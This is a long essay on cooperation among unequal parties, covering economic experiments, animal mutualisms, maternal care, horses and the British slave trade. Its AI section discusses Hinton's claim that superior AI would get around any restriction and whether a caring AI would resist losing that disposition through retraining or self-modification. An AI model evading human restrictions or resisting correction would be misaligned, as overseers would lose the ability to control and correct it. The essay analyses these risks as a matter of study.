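In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied a repeated game in which players differ in income and productivity. In each round, player i receives an endowment of e_i tokens and puts some into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the contribution by the player's productivity, r_i, and divides the fund equally among the n players. Because r_i is more than 1 but less than n, every token contributed makes the group richer and the contributor poorer. Another round follows with probability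 δ (delta), which plays the same role as w in the earlier threshold for repeated games.

Suppose that everyone contributes everything until someone holds back, after which nobody contributes again. Hauser and colleagues prove that if this threat can't sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can. It works only if every player with an endowment meets the condition

(δ/n) × (sum of r_j e_j over all the other players) ≥ (1 − r_i/n) × e_i.

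The right-hand side is what player i saves in one round by contributing nothing. The left-hand side is what the others' contributions are worth to player i, multiplied by the chance of another round, and it measures their leverage over player i. A rich player saves more by contributing nothing and, when the others are poor, has less to lose if they stop contributing.

Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them up. Each pair received 100 tokens per round in total and played for real money for at least twenty rounds; 203 pairs finished. The table shows what the players did and the lowest δ at which full cooperation is possible, calculated from the condition. The surplus is the pair's gain as a percentage of its tokens.

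| Treatment | Tokens and productivity | Lowest δ | Tokens contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 at 1.6; 50 at 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal wealth | 75 at 1.6; 25 at 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 at 1.9; 50 at 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 at 1.9; 25 at 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 at 1.3; 25 at 1.9 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

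In the last treatment, inequality makes full cooperation impossible. If both players contribute everything, the fund grows to 145 tokens and each gets 72.5. The rich player can get 75 by contributing nothing, so it has no reason to cooperate fully even if another round is certain. As in the case described earlier, the stronger side's disagreement point exceeds what it gets from cooperating.

In the treatment above it, inequality helps cooperation. When one player's productivity is 1.9 and the other's is 1.3, an equal split of tokens requires a δ of 0.37. The less productive player has more incentive to withhold tokens, because each one contributed returns only 0.65 to that player. Moving 25 tokens to the more productive player reduces what the less productive player can gain by withholding and increases what that player would lose if cooperation ended. The required δ falls to 0.23, and each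 player's income under full cooperation rises from 80 tokens to 87.5.

Giving the more productive player more tokens helps cooperation only up to a point. By Hauser and colleagues' formula for two players, cooperation is easiest when that player has about 69 tokens and the other has 31. Full cooperation becomes impossible again if the more productive player has more than about 93. When both players have a productivity of 1.6, the limit is 80 tokens for either player.

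Even in the worst treatment, people cooperated more than the condition might suggest. Poor but productive players contributed 62.9% of their tokens there, and rich players 39.7%. In about one round in eight, both put in exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. This leaves the rich player with 90 tokens and the poor one with 40, compared with 75 and 25 without cooperation. The arrangement is stable if δ is at least 0.37. The poor player therefore still had some leverage but got worse terms, as one would expect from Barry's complaint about bargains between unequals.

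Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the five treatments with students in Beijing and again found the largest surplus when the richer player was also more productive. The result held in groups of four. But it disappeared when they changed the fund to pay each player a fixed reward if contributions reached a threshold and nothing otherwise, much as efforts to avoid a climate tipping point either succeed or fail.

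Unequal endowments always reduced the surplus in the threshold game, whoever was more productive. Wang and colleagues think the players disagreed about what was fair. A rich player may want both to give the same amount, while a poor one may want both to give the same share of what they have. Pairs with unequal endowments missed the threshold especially often in the early rounds. Both players could gain from reaching the threshold even in a single round, so the rich player's independence was not the main problem. Inequality can therefore damage cooperation by making it harder to agree on terms, even if it gives no one a reason to stop cooperating.

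### What kings took

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave one player the power to take what other players had contributed, which nobody can do in the games above. Participants played once, in anonymous groups of four. Each had $10 and could put any part of it into a group fund. The experimenters tripled the contributions, and the four players shared the fund equally.

In the baseline game, all four players decided at once. In another version, three players decided first, and the fourth, the "boss", saw their contributions before choosing how much to add. In the "king" version, the fourth player also moved last, but could either contribute or take some or all of what the other three had put in.

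Cox and colleagues paired each version with one in which the fund started with $120 and players decided how much to withdraw. Every $3 withdrawn was worth $1 to the person who took it. Ordinary players and bosses could withdraw up to $30 each, while a king could withdraw everything the others had left. The possible payoffs were the same as in the first set of games, since leaving $30 in the full fund had the same effect as contributing $10 to an empty one.

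Kings took an average of only 63 cents from the fund when the other players had filled it themselves, after subtracting what some kings added. But when the fund had started full, they took about $48 of the roughly $70 that was left.

Kings gained little by taking so much. A player who leaves $3 in the fund gets 75 cents of it back, so withdrawing it brings a net gain of 25 cents and costs the other three players $2.25 in total. At these averages, the kings ended up about $4 richer than if they had taken nothing, and the other three ended up about $36 poorer in total.

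Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. In the first version, the fund held money only because the other players had chosen to contribute, so a king could see it as a gift. In the second, the fund started full and the other players withdrew money from it. They left it at nearly the same level as the contributors did in the first version, but to the king they looked like people who had already taken money for themselves.

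The other three players had no leverage in either version, because the game ended with the king's move, so the kings' power to take didn't by itself determine how much they took. Something like gratitude seems to have restrained them in one version but not the other. This is poor protection for the weak, because they can't choose how a powerful person will interpret what they do.

The averages imply that groups earned about $80 with a boss and $71 with a king when players filled the fund themselves, and $55 with a king when it started full. Groups could earn from $40, if nobody cooperated, to $120. Part of the loss arose because the players who moved first cooperated less when there was a king than in the baseline games. Bosses did much less harm. Groups earned somewhat less with a boss than without one when players had to fill the fund, and about the same when it started full. The samples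 were small, with nineteen groups in each king game and seven to nine in each of the others, but the results suggest that the power to take matters much more than moving last. Researchers have since extended this comparison to groups of language models.

### Stronger punishment

A stronger player can also use its power to punish partners who cheat, which might help cooperation. Cleaner fish are the usual example. They eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' mucus, and a client often swims away if bitten. When a male and a female clean a client together, the male, who is larger, chases the female if she cheats by eating mucus. She cheats less the next time and never retaliates.

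Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether people would behave similarly. They had 120 participants play fifty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. If both players cooperated, each gained one unit, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained three units and the cooperator lost two. After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took one unit from its target, and a strong player's took four. Either player could also sit out a round, and then neither gained or lost anything.

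A player who cheats a cooperator earns two units more than by cooperating. Punishment by a weak player reduces that gain to one unit, while punishment by a strong player leaves the cheat two units worse off than if they had cooperated. In theory, then, only strong players could make cheating unprofitable within a round.

| Share of rounds in which the player | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner |
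|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Punished a partner who had cooperated | 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Sat out | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

The first row leaves out rounds in which either player sat out, and the second covers only those in which the partner cooperated. Everyone cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one. That fits the idea that people behave better towards those who can hurt them, but the differences are only six or seven percentage points. Strong players still cooperated with weak partners in 78% of rounds. Weak players could stop cooperating or sit out, and over fifty rounds these options probably helped them more than their weak punishments did.

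Players who had defected were more likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, but being punished as well did not make them any more likely to do so. Weak players who were punished by a strong partner for defecting retaliated in 21% of the cases where retaliation could be observed, about the same rate as strong players facing strong partners. Bone and colleagues recorded no retaliation against weak partners, perhaps because losing one unit was too minor to resent, but there were few cases of any kind.

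Some strong players also abused their position. When a partner had just cooperated, strong players punished weak partners about twice as often as weak players punished strong ones. Weak players sat out almost a fifth of rounds with strong partners, so some seem to have preferred no interaction to a risky one.

Punishment may have had little room to increase cooperation because players could only cooperate fully or not at all. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) therefore let players choose any of six levels of cooperation, and raised the damage from a strong player's punishment to six units. Punishment by strong players still did not increase cooperation. Again, both strong and weak players cooperated most with strong partners.

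### Leaving a bully

Bone's weak players could avoid a harsh partner for a round but couldn't find a different partner. Foley and colleagues modelled what happens when weak players can. In each round of their model, each of twenty individuals visits another. Visitor and host compete for a resource, and each can be aggressive (a "hawk") or give way (a "dove"). A hawk facing a dove gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4, while two doves get 0.6 each. If two hawks fight, the lower-ranked gets nothing and the higher-ranked gets f, which measures how much rank matters.

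When f is low, the individuals learn a convention that avoids fights, such as visitors always playing hawk and hosts always playing dove. Individuals who visit and host equally often then average 0.7 per meeting, more than they would get by always sharing.

Once f reaches 0.4, the highest-ranked individual stops following the convention. Against another hawk, it gets at least as much by fighting as by giving way, and against a dove it always does better as a hawk. It therefore becomes a bully, playing hawk both at home and away. If partners meet at random, more individuals become bullies as f rises. The lowest-ranked individual loses every fight, so it does best by always giving way once its opponents play hawk more than half the time. Near f = 0.7 the convention collapses, and the top half of the ranking always plays hawk while the bottom half always gives way.

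Free choice of partner prevents this collapse. Individuals learn not to visit bullies, and bullies never make up more than about a fifth of the population, even when f is close to 1. Bullies can still visit others, and hosts can't turn them away. But hosts give way to every visitor under this convention, so a bully takes no more from them than anyone else would. Each individual makes one visit per round and receives one visitor on average, earning about 1.4 in total, while a bully whom nobody visits loses the income from hosting and earns only 1.

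An isolated bully still keeps its rank and would win any fight. In the third version of the model, rank depends on how much each individual has earned. Those who cooperate well attract many visitors, grow rich and rise in rank. They then become aggressive, others stop visiting them, and they lose their power. This cycle repeats, but most of the population sticks to the convention and no one keeps a high rank for long.

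This result requires both conditions, because individuals who can't choose their partners can't isolate a bully, and isolation doesn't weaken a bully whose rank doesn't depend on what others bring. The individuals don't have to plan together or risk a fight, as members of Gavrilets's coalitions do. However, the bully in the model lives entirely off its dealings with others. A ruler with a full granary, or any agent that can produce what it needs by itself, would lose much less if everyone left. The model also assumes that individuals lose nothing by leaving and that the bully can't stop them.

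In the model in *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ahmed and Karlapalem, 2014), individuals avoid exploiters without remembering who cheated them. They avoid partners who are much richer or poorer than they are, and exploiters are left out because they quickly become richer than the individuals they exploit. Cooperation becomes common if the cost of helping is less than about half the benefit. It sometimes collapses, because when nearly everyone cooperates, less selective individuals find more games to play and do slightly better, so the population gradually becomes tolerant enough for exploiters to return.

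Free choice of partner can also make the weak worse off, because the strong can leave too. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment in which half of the 336 participants chose their partners and the rest were assigned theirs. Each group of eight mixed people with high and low endowments and high and low productivity. Wang and colleagues point out that productive people prefer to deal with one another, so inequality can lead to more inequality. Being able to leave protects someone who has an acceptable alternative, but a person with little to offer may find that nobody else wants them.

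### Does power change people?

In most of these games, the strong treat the weak worse when they gain by it. Kaj Sotala, who writes about risks from AI, has suggested that people may have evolved to do this. Sotala argues that a party with enough power over another can often gain more by exploiting it than by cooperating, in reply to people who expect AI systems to cooperate with humans because game theory shows that cooperation is beneficial. If exploitation was also often the better option for our ancestors, human brains should have evolved to take advantage of power, and people should exploit others more when they have more power over them.

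The prediction is about how a person's behaviour changes with power, so showing that powerful people are often selfish isn't enough to support it, since selfish people may be more likely to seek power. Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, dealt with this by assigning power to participants. In their version of the dictator game, a leader decided the payouts for a whole group. Leaders could choose an option that was good for everyone, or one that paid them more but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers a leader had and how many options the leader could choose from.

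In an experiment with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher on honesty were less corrupt at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high baseline testosterone.

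This supports Sotala's prediction, but it is weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation. A leader with more followers can gain more by cheating them, and this is easy to see, so people might respond to the temptation without any special adaptation for power. It is also unclear how often our ancestors could exploit others safely. In bands like those Boehm described, a man who abused his strength might be killed for it, which would have favoured restraint, or at least a good sense of when abuse was safe. Singh and Glowacki's evidence of early hierarchies makes Sotala's explanation more plausible, since some people may have held secure power for long periods.

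Research on the psychology of power has also replicated poorly. The best-known case is "power posing". In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that standing or sitting in an expansive posture for a couple of minutes changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to take risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 200 people. Participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to take risks did not change. Carney later said the effect was not real.

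Galinsky and colleagues (2006) reported that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about twenty universities, included one of Galinsky's experiments and did not find this effect.

These failures mostly concern attempts to make people *feel* powerful. Cox's kings and Bendahan's leaders had actual power over other people's money, so the failures don't directly undermine those findings. Still, other researchers should repeat Bendahan's results about testosterone and honesty before anyone relies on them much. The simpler finding, that people take more when they can take more, has better support because the kings who faced a full fund also took more.

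### Which inequalities do harm?

The evidence is clearest about the power to take. Kings reduced what their groups earned, both by taking and because the other players expected them to take. Moving last did little harm by itself, as shown by bosses, who also moved last but could not take.

A wealth gap harms cooperation when it makes the richer party nearly as well off alone, as in Hauser's treatments with unequal wealth, or when the parties must agree on how to divide a burden. A gap that is not extreme can be harmless or even useful if the richer party is also more productive and every contribution adds to the common fund.

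Pairs whose members differed only in productivity contributed as much as equal pairs did, and their members earned about the same. When partners differed in their ability to punish, the weaker one cooperated slightly more and the stronger one slightly less. The main danger was that some strong players punished partners who had done nothing wrong.

Inequality in the ability to leave may matter most, but it has the least direct evidence. In Foley's model, taking away free choice of partner lets bullies divide the population into two classes. No experiment here let one player leave but not the other. Bone's weak players could at least sit out a round, and the strong players mostly cooperated with them. The players who faced a king could not leave once they had made their choice.

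## Mothers, microbes and farm animals: care and dependence between unequals

A newborn baby has even less power than the players who faced a king. It can't add to a common fund, punish anyone or leave, yet most parents feed and protect their children for years. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, points out that care for the young, the old and the ill doesn't fit "social contract" accounts of cooperation, which include Gauthier's.

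### Why a mother feeds a helpless infant

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, explains how such care could evolve. Selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain (b), multiplied by relatedness (r), exceeds the helper's loss (c). Suppose that nursing raises an infant's chance of growing up from 10% to 60%, but delays the mother's next pregnancy, so she can expect to raise 0.3 fewer children later. Her relatedness to this infant and to any later child is one half. Nursing therefore brings her a genetic gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against a loss of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Selection favours nursing, even though the infant can't repay her or punish neglect.

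The result depends on the infant's prospects. In a drought, with nobody to help, nursing might raise its chance of survival only to 30%. The gain is 0.10, less than the loss, so selection favours a mother who gives up on this infant and tries again later.

These figures are invented, but real mothers have faced such choices. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, argues that human maternal love is not automatic. When she wrote, nobody had reported a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injuring her own infant, and abandonment was extremely rare among primates other than humans and one family of small South American monkeys. Human mothers vary much more in how they treat their infants. According to the Paris police, women other than the mother nursed 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in the city in 1780. About 80% of babies nursed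 by their mother or a live-in nurse survived, compared with 60% to 70% of those sent to a nurse in the country. Most parents who sent their babies away were working people who needed the wife's labour to keep a shop or other business going.

Hrdy thinks mothers have innate responses whose strength depends on their circumstances, whereas some historians concluded that maternal instinct is a myth. Hrdy and Burkart (2020) explain in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* that nursing, for instance, releases hormones that strengthen a mother's attachment, so a mother who sends her baby away at once may never become strongly attached to it. They add that even an experienced mother's commitment falters when she has no social support.

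### Shared child-rearing as a source of sympathy

Hrdy traces human sympathy to the help that mothers needed. A chimpanzee mother holds her infant almost constantly for its first six months and won't let others take it. Among human foragers, other members of the group hold a baby from its first days, start feeding it before it is weaned and continue for years. Biologists call this cooperative breeding, and it occurs in about 9% of bird species and 3% of mammals.

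In her *Natural History* article *Meet the Alloparents* (2009), Hrdy suggests that the change began around 1.8 million years ago. As Africa became cooler and drier, people relied more on foods such as deeply buried tubers, which children couldn't dig up or process. Mothers who had help could wean their babies earlier and conceive again sooner, which left them with several dependent children and an even greater need for help.

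An infant raised in this way had to win attention from people who might withhold it. Infants who were best at reading moods, and at smiling and babbling at the right moment, got more food and survived more often. Hrdy argues that over many generations this made humans unusually interested in what others think and feel. Infants also affect their carers. Hrdy and Burkart report that a few hours of close contact with a baby can raise its grandparents' levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding.

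Hrdy's account doesn't require war. In *How Humans Became Such Other-Regarding Apes* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she asks why chimpanzees, which also have enemies, didn't become more cooperative over the last seven million years. Langergraber and colleagues later asked a similar question. Her account doesn't require equal strength either, since a carer is far stronger than a baby. But the adults in it do depend on one another. A mother who needs her sister's help next year has a reason to treat her well now, as hunting partners do in Tomasello's account.

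Kinship can explain some of the help. In traditional societies, 40% or more of people commonly die before adulthood, and in some circumstances a grandmother's presence halves the risk. If a woman's help reduces the deaths among her daughter's five children from two to one, she saves one grandchild. Her relatedness to a grandchild is one quarter, compared with one half to her own child, so saving the grandchild is genetically worth half a child of her own. A woman past menopause gives up no children of her own by helping, so even a small benefit to her grandchildren can make it worthwhile.

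Relatedness explains much less about help from the rest of the group. Among the Mardu of Australia, the average relatedness between women in a group was 11%. By Hamilton's rule, a woman with that degree of relatedness to another should help her only if the benefit is more than nine times what the helper loses. Hrdy notes that helpers often step in when they have energy to spare or no chance to breed. Some animals help because the mother of the young can threaten them, though the young themselves have no power over them. A dominant female meerkat may kill a low-ranking female's pups, and the low-ranking female may nurse the dominant female's pups because this makes the group more likely to tolerate her.

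The best evidence that shared care produces a more general kindness comes from marmosets and tamarins. In experiments, these monkeys were much readier than chimpanzees to deliver food to a neighbour, even an unrelated one. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* describes a comparison of fifteen primate species, including humans, in which the amount of care given by individuals other than the mother best predicted a species' willingness to provide food for others. Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in that comparison belonged to the marmoset and tamarin family, so they may resemble each other because they are related. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, report the same pattern in birds, which makes shared ancestry a less likely explanation.

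*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* argues that helpers may need only the mechanisms that already make parents respond to begging young. If so, shared care needn't have created any new concern for the welfare of adults. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* notes that scholars also disagree about whether humans count as cooperative breeders.

Hrdy's theory also combines skill at reading others with concern for them, though the two can occur separately. A child who reads an adult's mood to get food may not care about the adult, and a swindler could use the same skill. Concern for the weak has to come from the carers, and the critics' explanation would be enough to account for it, because carers need no other motive if ordinary parental feelings can respond to someone else's baby.

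### Care for strangers and other species

Parental feelings can prompt great effort that doesn't help spread the carer's genes. Hrdy's neighbour had a Jack Russell terrier that chased a mother cat away and nursed the kittens herself. People adopt the children of strangers, spend large sums on old dogs, and stand for hours in cold water trying to get a stranded whale back to sea. Relatedness in these cases is effectively zero, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason for such care to evolve.

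In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), the primatologist Frans de Waal argued that empathy probably began with parental care, because parents who responded to their young's distress raised more of them. But an animal that feels empathy needn't know or care why it evolved, so this origin doesn't limit empathy to kin. Someone who comforts a crying child, for example, is responding to the child, whoever its parents are.

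This is strong evidence against the idea that decent treatment always depends on what the weaker party can do in return. It is weaker evidence about how far we can rely on such care. The anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that most adoptive parents in several Pacific island societies were close relatives of the child, so adoption doesn't always reach far beyond the family. People who love their dog usually eat pork, and many who would help a stranded whale have never thought about the fish they eat. Whether an animal receives care seems to depend on whether people meet it, whether its distress moves them, and what they would have to give up for it.

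### Root bacteria and mitochondria

Partners can also cooperate for millions of years without caring for each other. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps on their roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugar. This conversion uses a lot of energy, so we might expect a strain that took the sugar without converting any nitrogen to spread.

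Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what prevents this in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003). They replaced the air around some of the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left normally cooperative bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. These bacteria had about half the reproductive success of those in normal air. The same thing happened whether the researchers treated whole plants, half of a root system or single lumps. The plants seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to lumps that produced little nitrogen. Since the bacteria had not changed genetically, the plants must have been responding to how much nitrogen they received. Legumes also form fewer lumps in soil already rich in nitrogen, where even bacteria that fix a lot of it are less useful.

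Mitochondria are a more extreme case. These structures, which release energy inside our cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus. Human mitochondria retain 37 genes and import nearly all of their roughly one thousand kinds of protein, so they can't live or multiply alone. They also pass almost entirely from mother to child, so they usually do well only if the mother does.

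The host's control isn't complete. In many plants, mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so they lose nothing if the plant makes no pollen, and may gain if it makes more seeds instead. Some of these plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

A host can lose its mitochondria even after such a long partnership. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that appears to have none, although its ancestors did. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by breaking down sugars without mitochondria. Mitochondria normally also have the essential task of assembling the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need, but this lineage acquired bacterial genes that let it assemble them elsewhere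 in the cell. Once the host had this substitute, natural selection no longer preserved the mitochondria.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) draws on this biology for a formal model of humans and AI. Mohseni observes that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners are not balanced partnerships, and that partnerships often break down when one side stops needing the other.

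### Working horses and farm animals

People who owned horses needed their labour and could also feel affection for them. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, and roughly a quarter of its cropland grew their feed. Then tractors, lorries and cars took over their work, and by 1960 only about three million remained. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many unwanted animals for slaughter.

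Farmers may have been as fond of their horses in 1940 as in 1910, but few would feed a team whose work was worth less than its feed. The horses could not change this by refusing to work, because farmers with tractors did not need their labor. The American horse population later recovered to around seven million, and people keep most of these animals for riding, sport or company. Care and enjoyment can therefore support a population that has lost its economic value, though in this case at a much smaller size.

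Chickens are in the opposite position. They are useful, and more than twenty billion are alive at any time. Mohseni cites the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Measured by offspring, chickens have done very well from it. But farmers kill most meat chickens at about six weeks old, and in many countries hatcheries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds on their first day, because they will never lay eggs and they grow too slowly to sell as meat. A bird's usefulness gives its owner a reason to keep it alive and productive, but not necessarily a reason to give it a good life.

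The table sorts these cases by what protects the weaker party.

| Weaker party | Main protection | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Shared genes, which led parents to evolve care | The infant's prospects are poor or its mother has no help |
| Root bacteria | Continuing usefulness | They fix too little nitrogen, or the soil has plenty |
| Working horse | Continuing usefulness | A machine does the work more cheaply |
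| Mitochondria | Usefulness, and the host's control of their reproduction | The host acquires a substitute |
| Farm animals | Usefulness, and the owner's control of their reproduction | The individual or the breed stops being profitable |

When the stronger party controls the weaker party's reproduction, it removes a reason for conflict, which protects the weaker party. Mitochondria that can multiply only when their host does are less of a threat to it, and breeders have made dogs and cattle safer to live with by not breeding from dangerous ones. But the same control lets the stronger party determine how many of the weaker there will be and what they will be like.

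Adopted children and pets don't fit any of these categories well. They share few or no recent ancestors with their carers, and often have no practical use. Care that evolved for other recipients protects them, along with laws and neighbours who may step in if that care fails.

### Should AI have maternal instincts?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants AI developers to imitate the relationship between mother and infant. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reported his remarks at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because AI systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around any restriction. He said developers should build in "maternal instincts", so that the systems "really care about people" even after they become more powerful.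 He could think of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to do this technically.

A baby controls its mother only because she cares about it. Its cry would influence an indifferent person only by being a nuisance. Hinton is therefore proposing that humans rely on being cared for after they have lost their leverage. This is at least consistent with the evidence from parents.

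By June 2026 Hinton was also using the theory that war shaped human nature. He said that competition between bands had made people loyal to their own tribe and very nasty to others, and that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would produce things that "aren't nice beings towards us" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). The comparison is loose, because companies, unlike natural selection, choose what to build. Still, if competition favours systems that work well for their makers or for each other, people in general could end up as an out-group.

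Several people rejected the proposal. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told Egan that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Babies make few decisions and they grow up, whereas humans in Hinton's picture would always be the weaker party. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses a similar danger, that powerful AI carers might spoil people and make them passive. It also points out that care in the ordinary sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. Even a mother's love is usually for her own children, so an AI with maternal feelings might favour some people at the expense of others.

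Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, told the same conference that building collaborative relationships between humans and AI would be smarter than instilling human values. Collaboration gives people some leverage while AI systems need them, but the horses had that kind of relationship with farmers too. Collaboration therefore doesn't answer Hinton's worry about what happens later.

An article on TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Hrdy's work supports the criticism, since fathers, grandmothers and older siblings raise children too, but Hinton's argument would work equally well with any devoted carer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that language models are not beings, only systems trained to predict what beings say. If he is right, they may be unable to feel affection, but they could still protect people or harm them, and that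 behaviour matters most for Hinton's purpose.

Maternal care has a cause that AI lacks. According to *Beyond Doom with AI*, Hinton mentions instincts, hormones and social pressure, but the instincts and hormones exist because children carry their mothers' genes. Shared genes made care spread, and they still preserve it, because a mutation that makes mothers indifferent tends to disappear along with the children who die of neglect. An AI system that stopped caring about people would not automatically have fewer successors.

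Developers would have to supply the original concern themselves. Balogh (2026) proves a simple version of this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. If neither a learner's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, it will learn the same behaviour whether its actions help or harm that person. De Waal's argument gives some reason to think that care, once present, needn't depend on shared genes, but his examples are all mammals that already had parental feelings. A contributor to *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* stresses that an AI isn't even an animal, and that any resemblance to us comes from how we shaped it.

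Hinton expects most caring AI systems to keep their maternal instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is plausible for a system that already cares and understands what it would be giving up. A loving mother would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her child. But a disposition can weaken by accident or because someone retrains the system. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton questioned in October 2026 whether the protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code. Balogh's artificial learners kept to their rules of care in a very small simulated world, but Balogh has no general result showing that they would choose to keep the mechanism that made them do so.

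People could do the second job of shared genes by deciding which systems to copy and which to shut down, much as breeders did with dogs. They would need to tell real care from a good imitation. Hrdy's account of infants is a warning, because selection by carers favored whatever won them over. People would also need to keep control of the copying. If they lost it, even a slight disadvantage to caring systems could add up. In Bowles's calculation for human altruism, a 3% disadvantage took 150 generations to make a common trait rare. If developers, or AI systems themselves, replaced each generation of AI after a month, 150 generations would take twelve and a half years.

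## The end of the British slave trade and the widening of the vote

Mothers and pet owners often care for someone who has no power over them, but it is less obvious that a whole nation can do the same. In 1807 Britain, then the world's leading slave trader, banned the trade. Over the next 120 years its rulers also gave the vote to people they had long kept from power. In both cases a strong group gave something up for a much weaker one, and historians disagree about how much anyone forced it to.

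### From the first petitions to the naval patrols

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone acted on that belief. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes the same gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

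Most people of colour in Britain were already free by 1772, when the ruling in Somerset v Stewart convinced many people that slavery had no legal standing in England. Many had freed themselves by running away, as Simon Newman argues in research described in Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025). Escape was much harder from a ship or a plantation.

In 1787 abolitionists founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Their petitions of 1791–92 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous, and the Commons narrowly rejected six more bills between 1795 and 1805. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, a government committed to abolition took office. Parliament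 banned the trade to captured colonies that year and the whole British trade in 1807.

The 1807 Act did not free existing slaves. Abolitionists had hoped that planters who couldn't buy new slaves would take better care of the ones they had. When this didn't happen, they began a second campaign in 1823, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies. It paid the owners £20 million. The freed people got no money and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

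Other countries kept trading slaves. Britain had fewer than ten ships on patrol off West Africa before 1835, and about thirty by the late 1840s. At the peak, anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers took roughly three million people across the Atlantic after 1807, as Richards (2025) notes in *Bonds of freedom*, and many of the people the navy "freed" ended up in new forms of bondage. The trade collapsed only when the countries that bought slaves closed their markets. Brazil did so in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships, and Cuba followed in 1867.

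Even in this campaign, Britain was careful about whom it offended. It searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission, but backed down in 1841 and 1858 when the United States objected.

### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that from 1808 to 1867 Britain lost about 1.8% of its national income every year and about 5,000 lives in all, most of them to disease. For comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national product in aid that recipients did not have to spend in the donor country.

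| Source of loss | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
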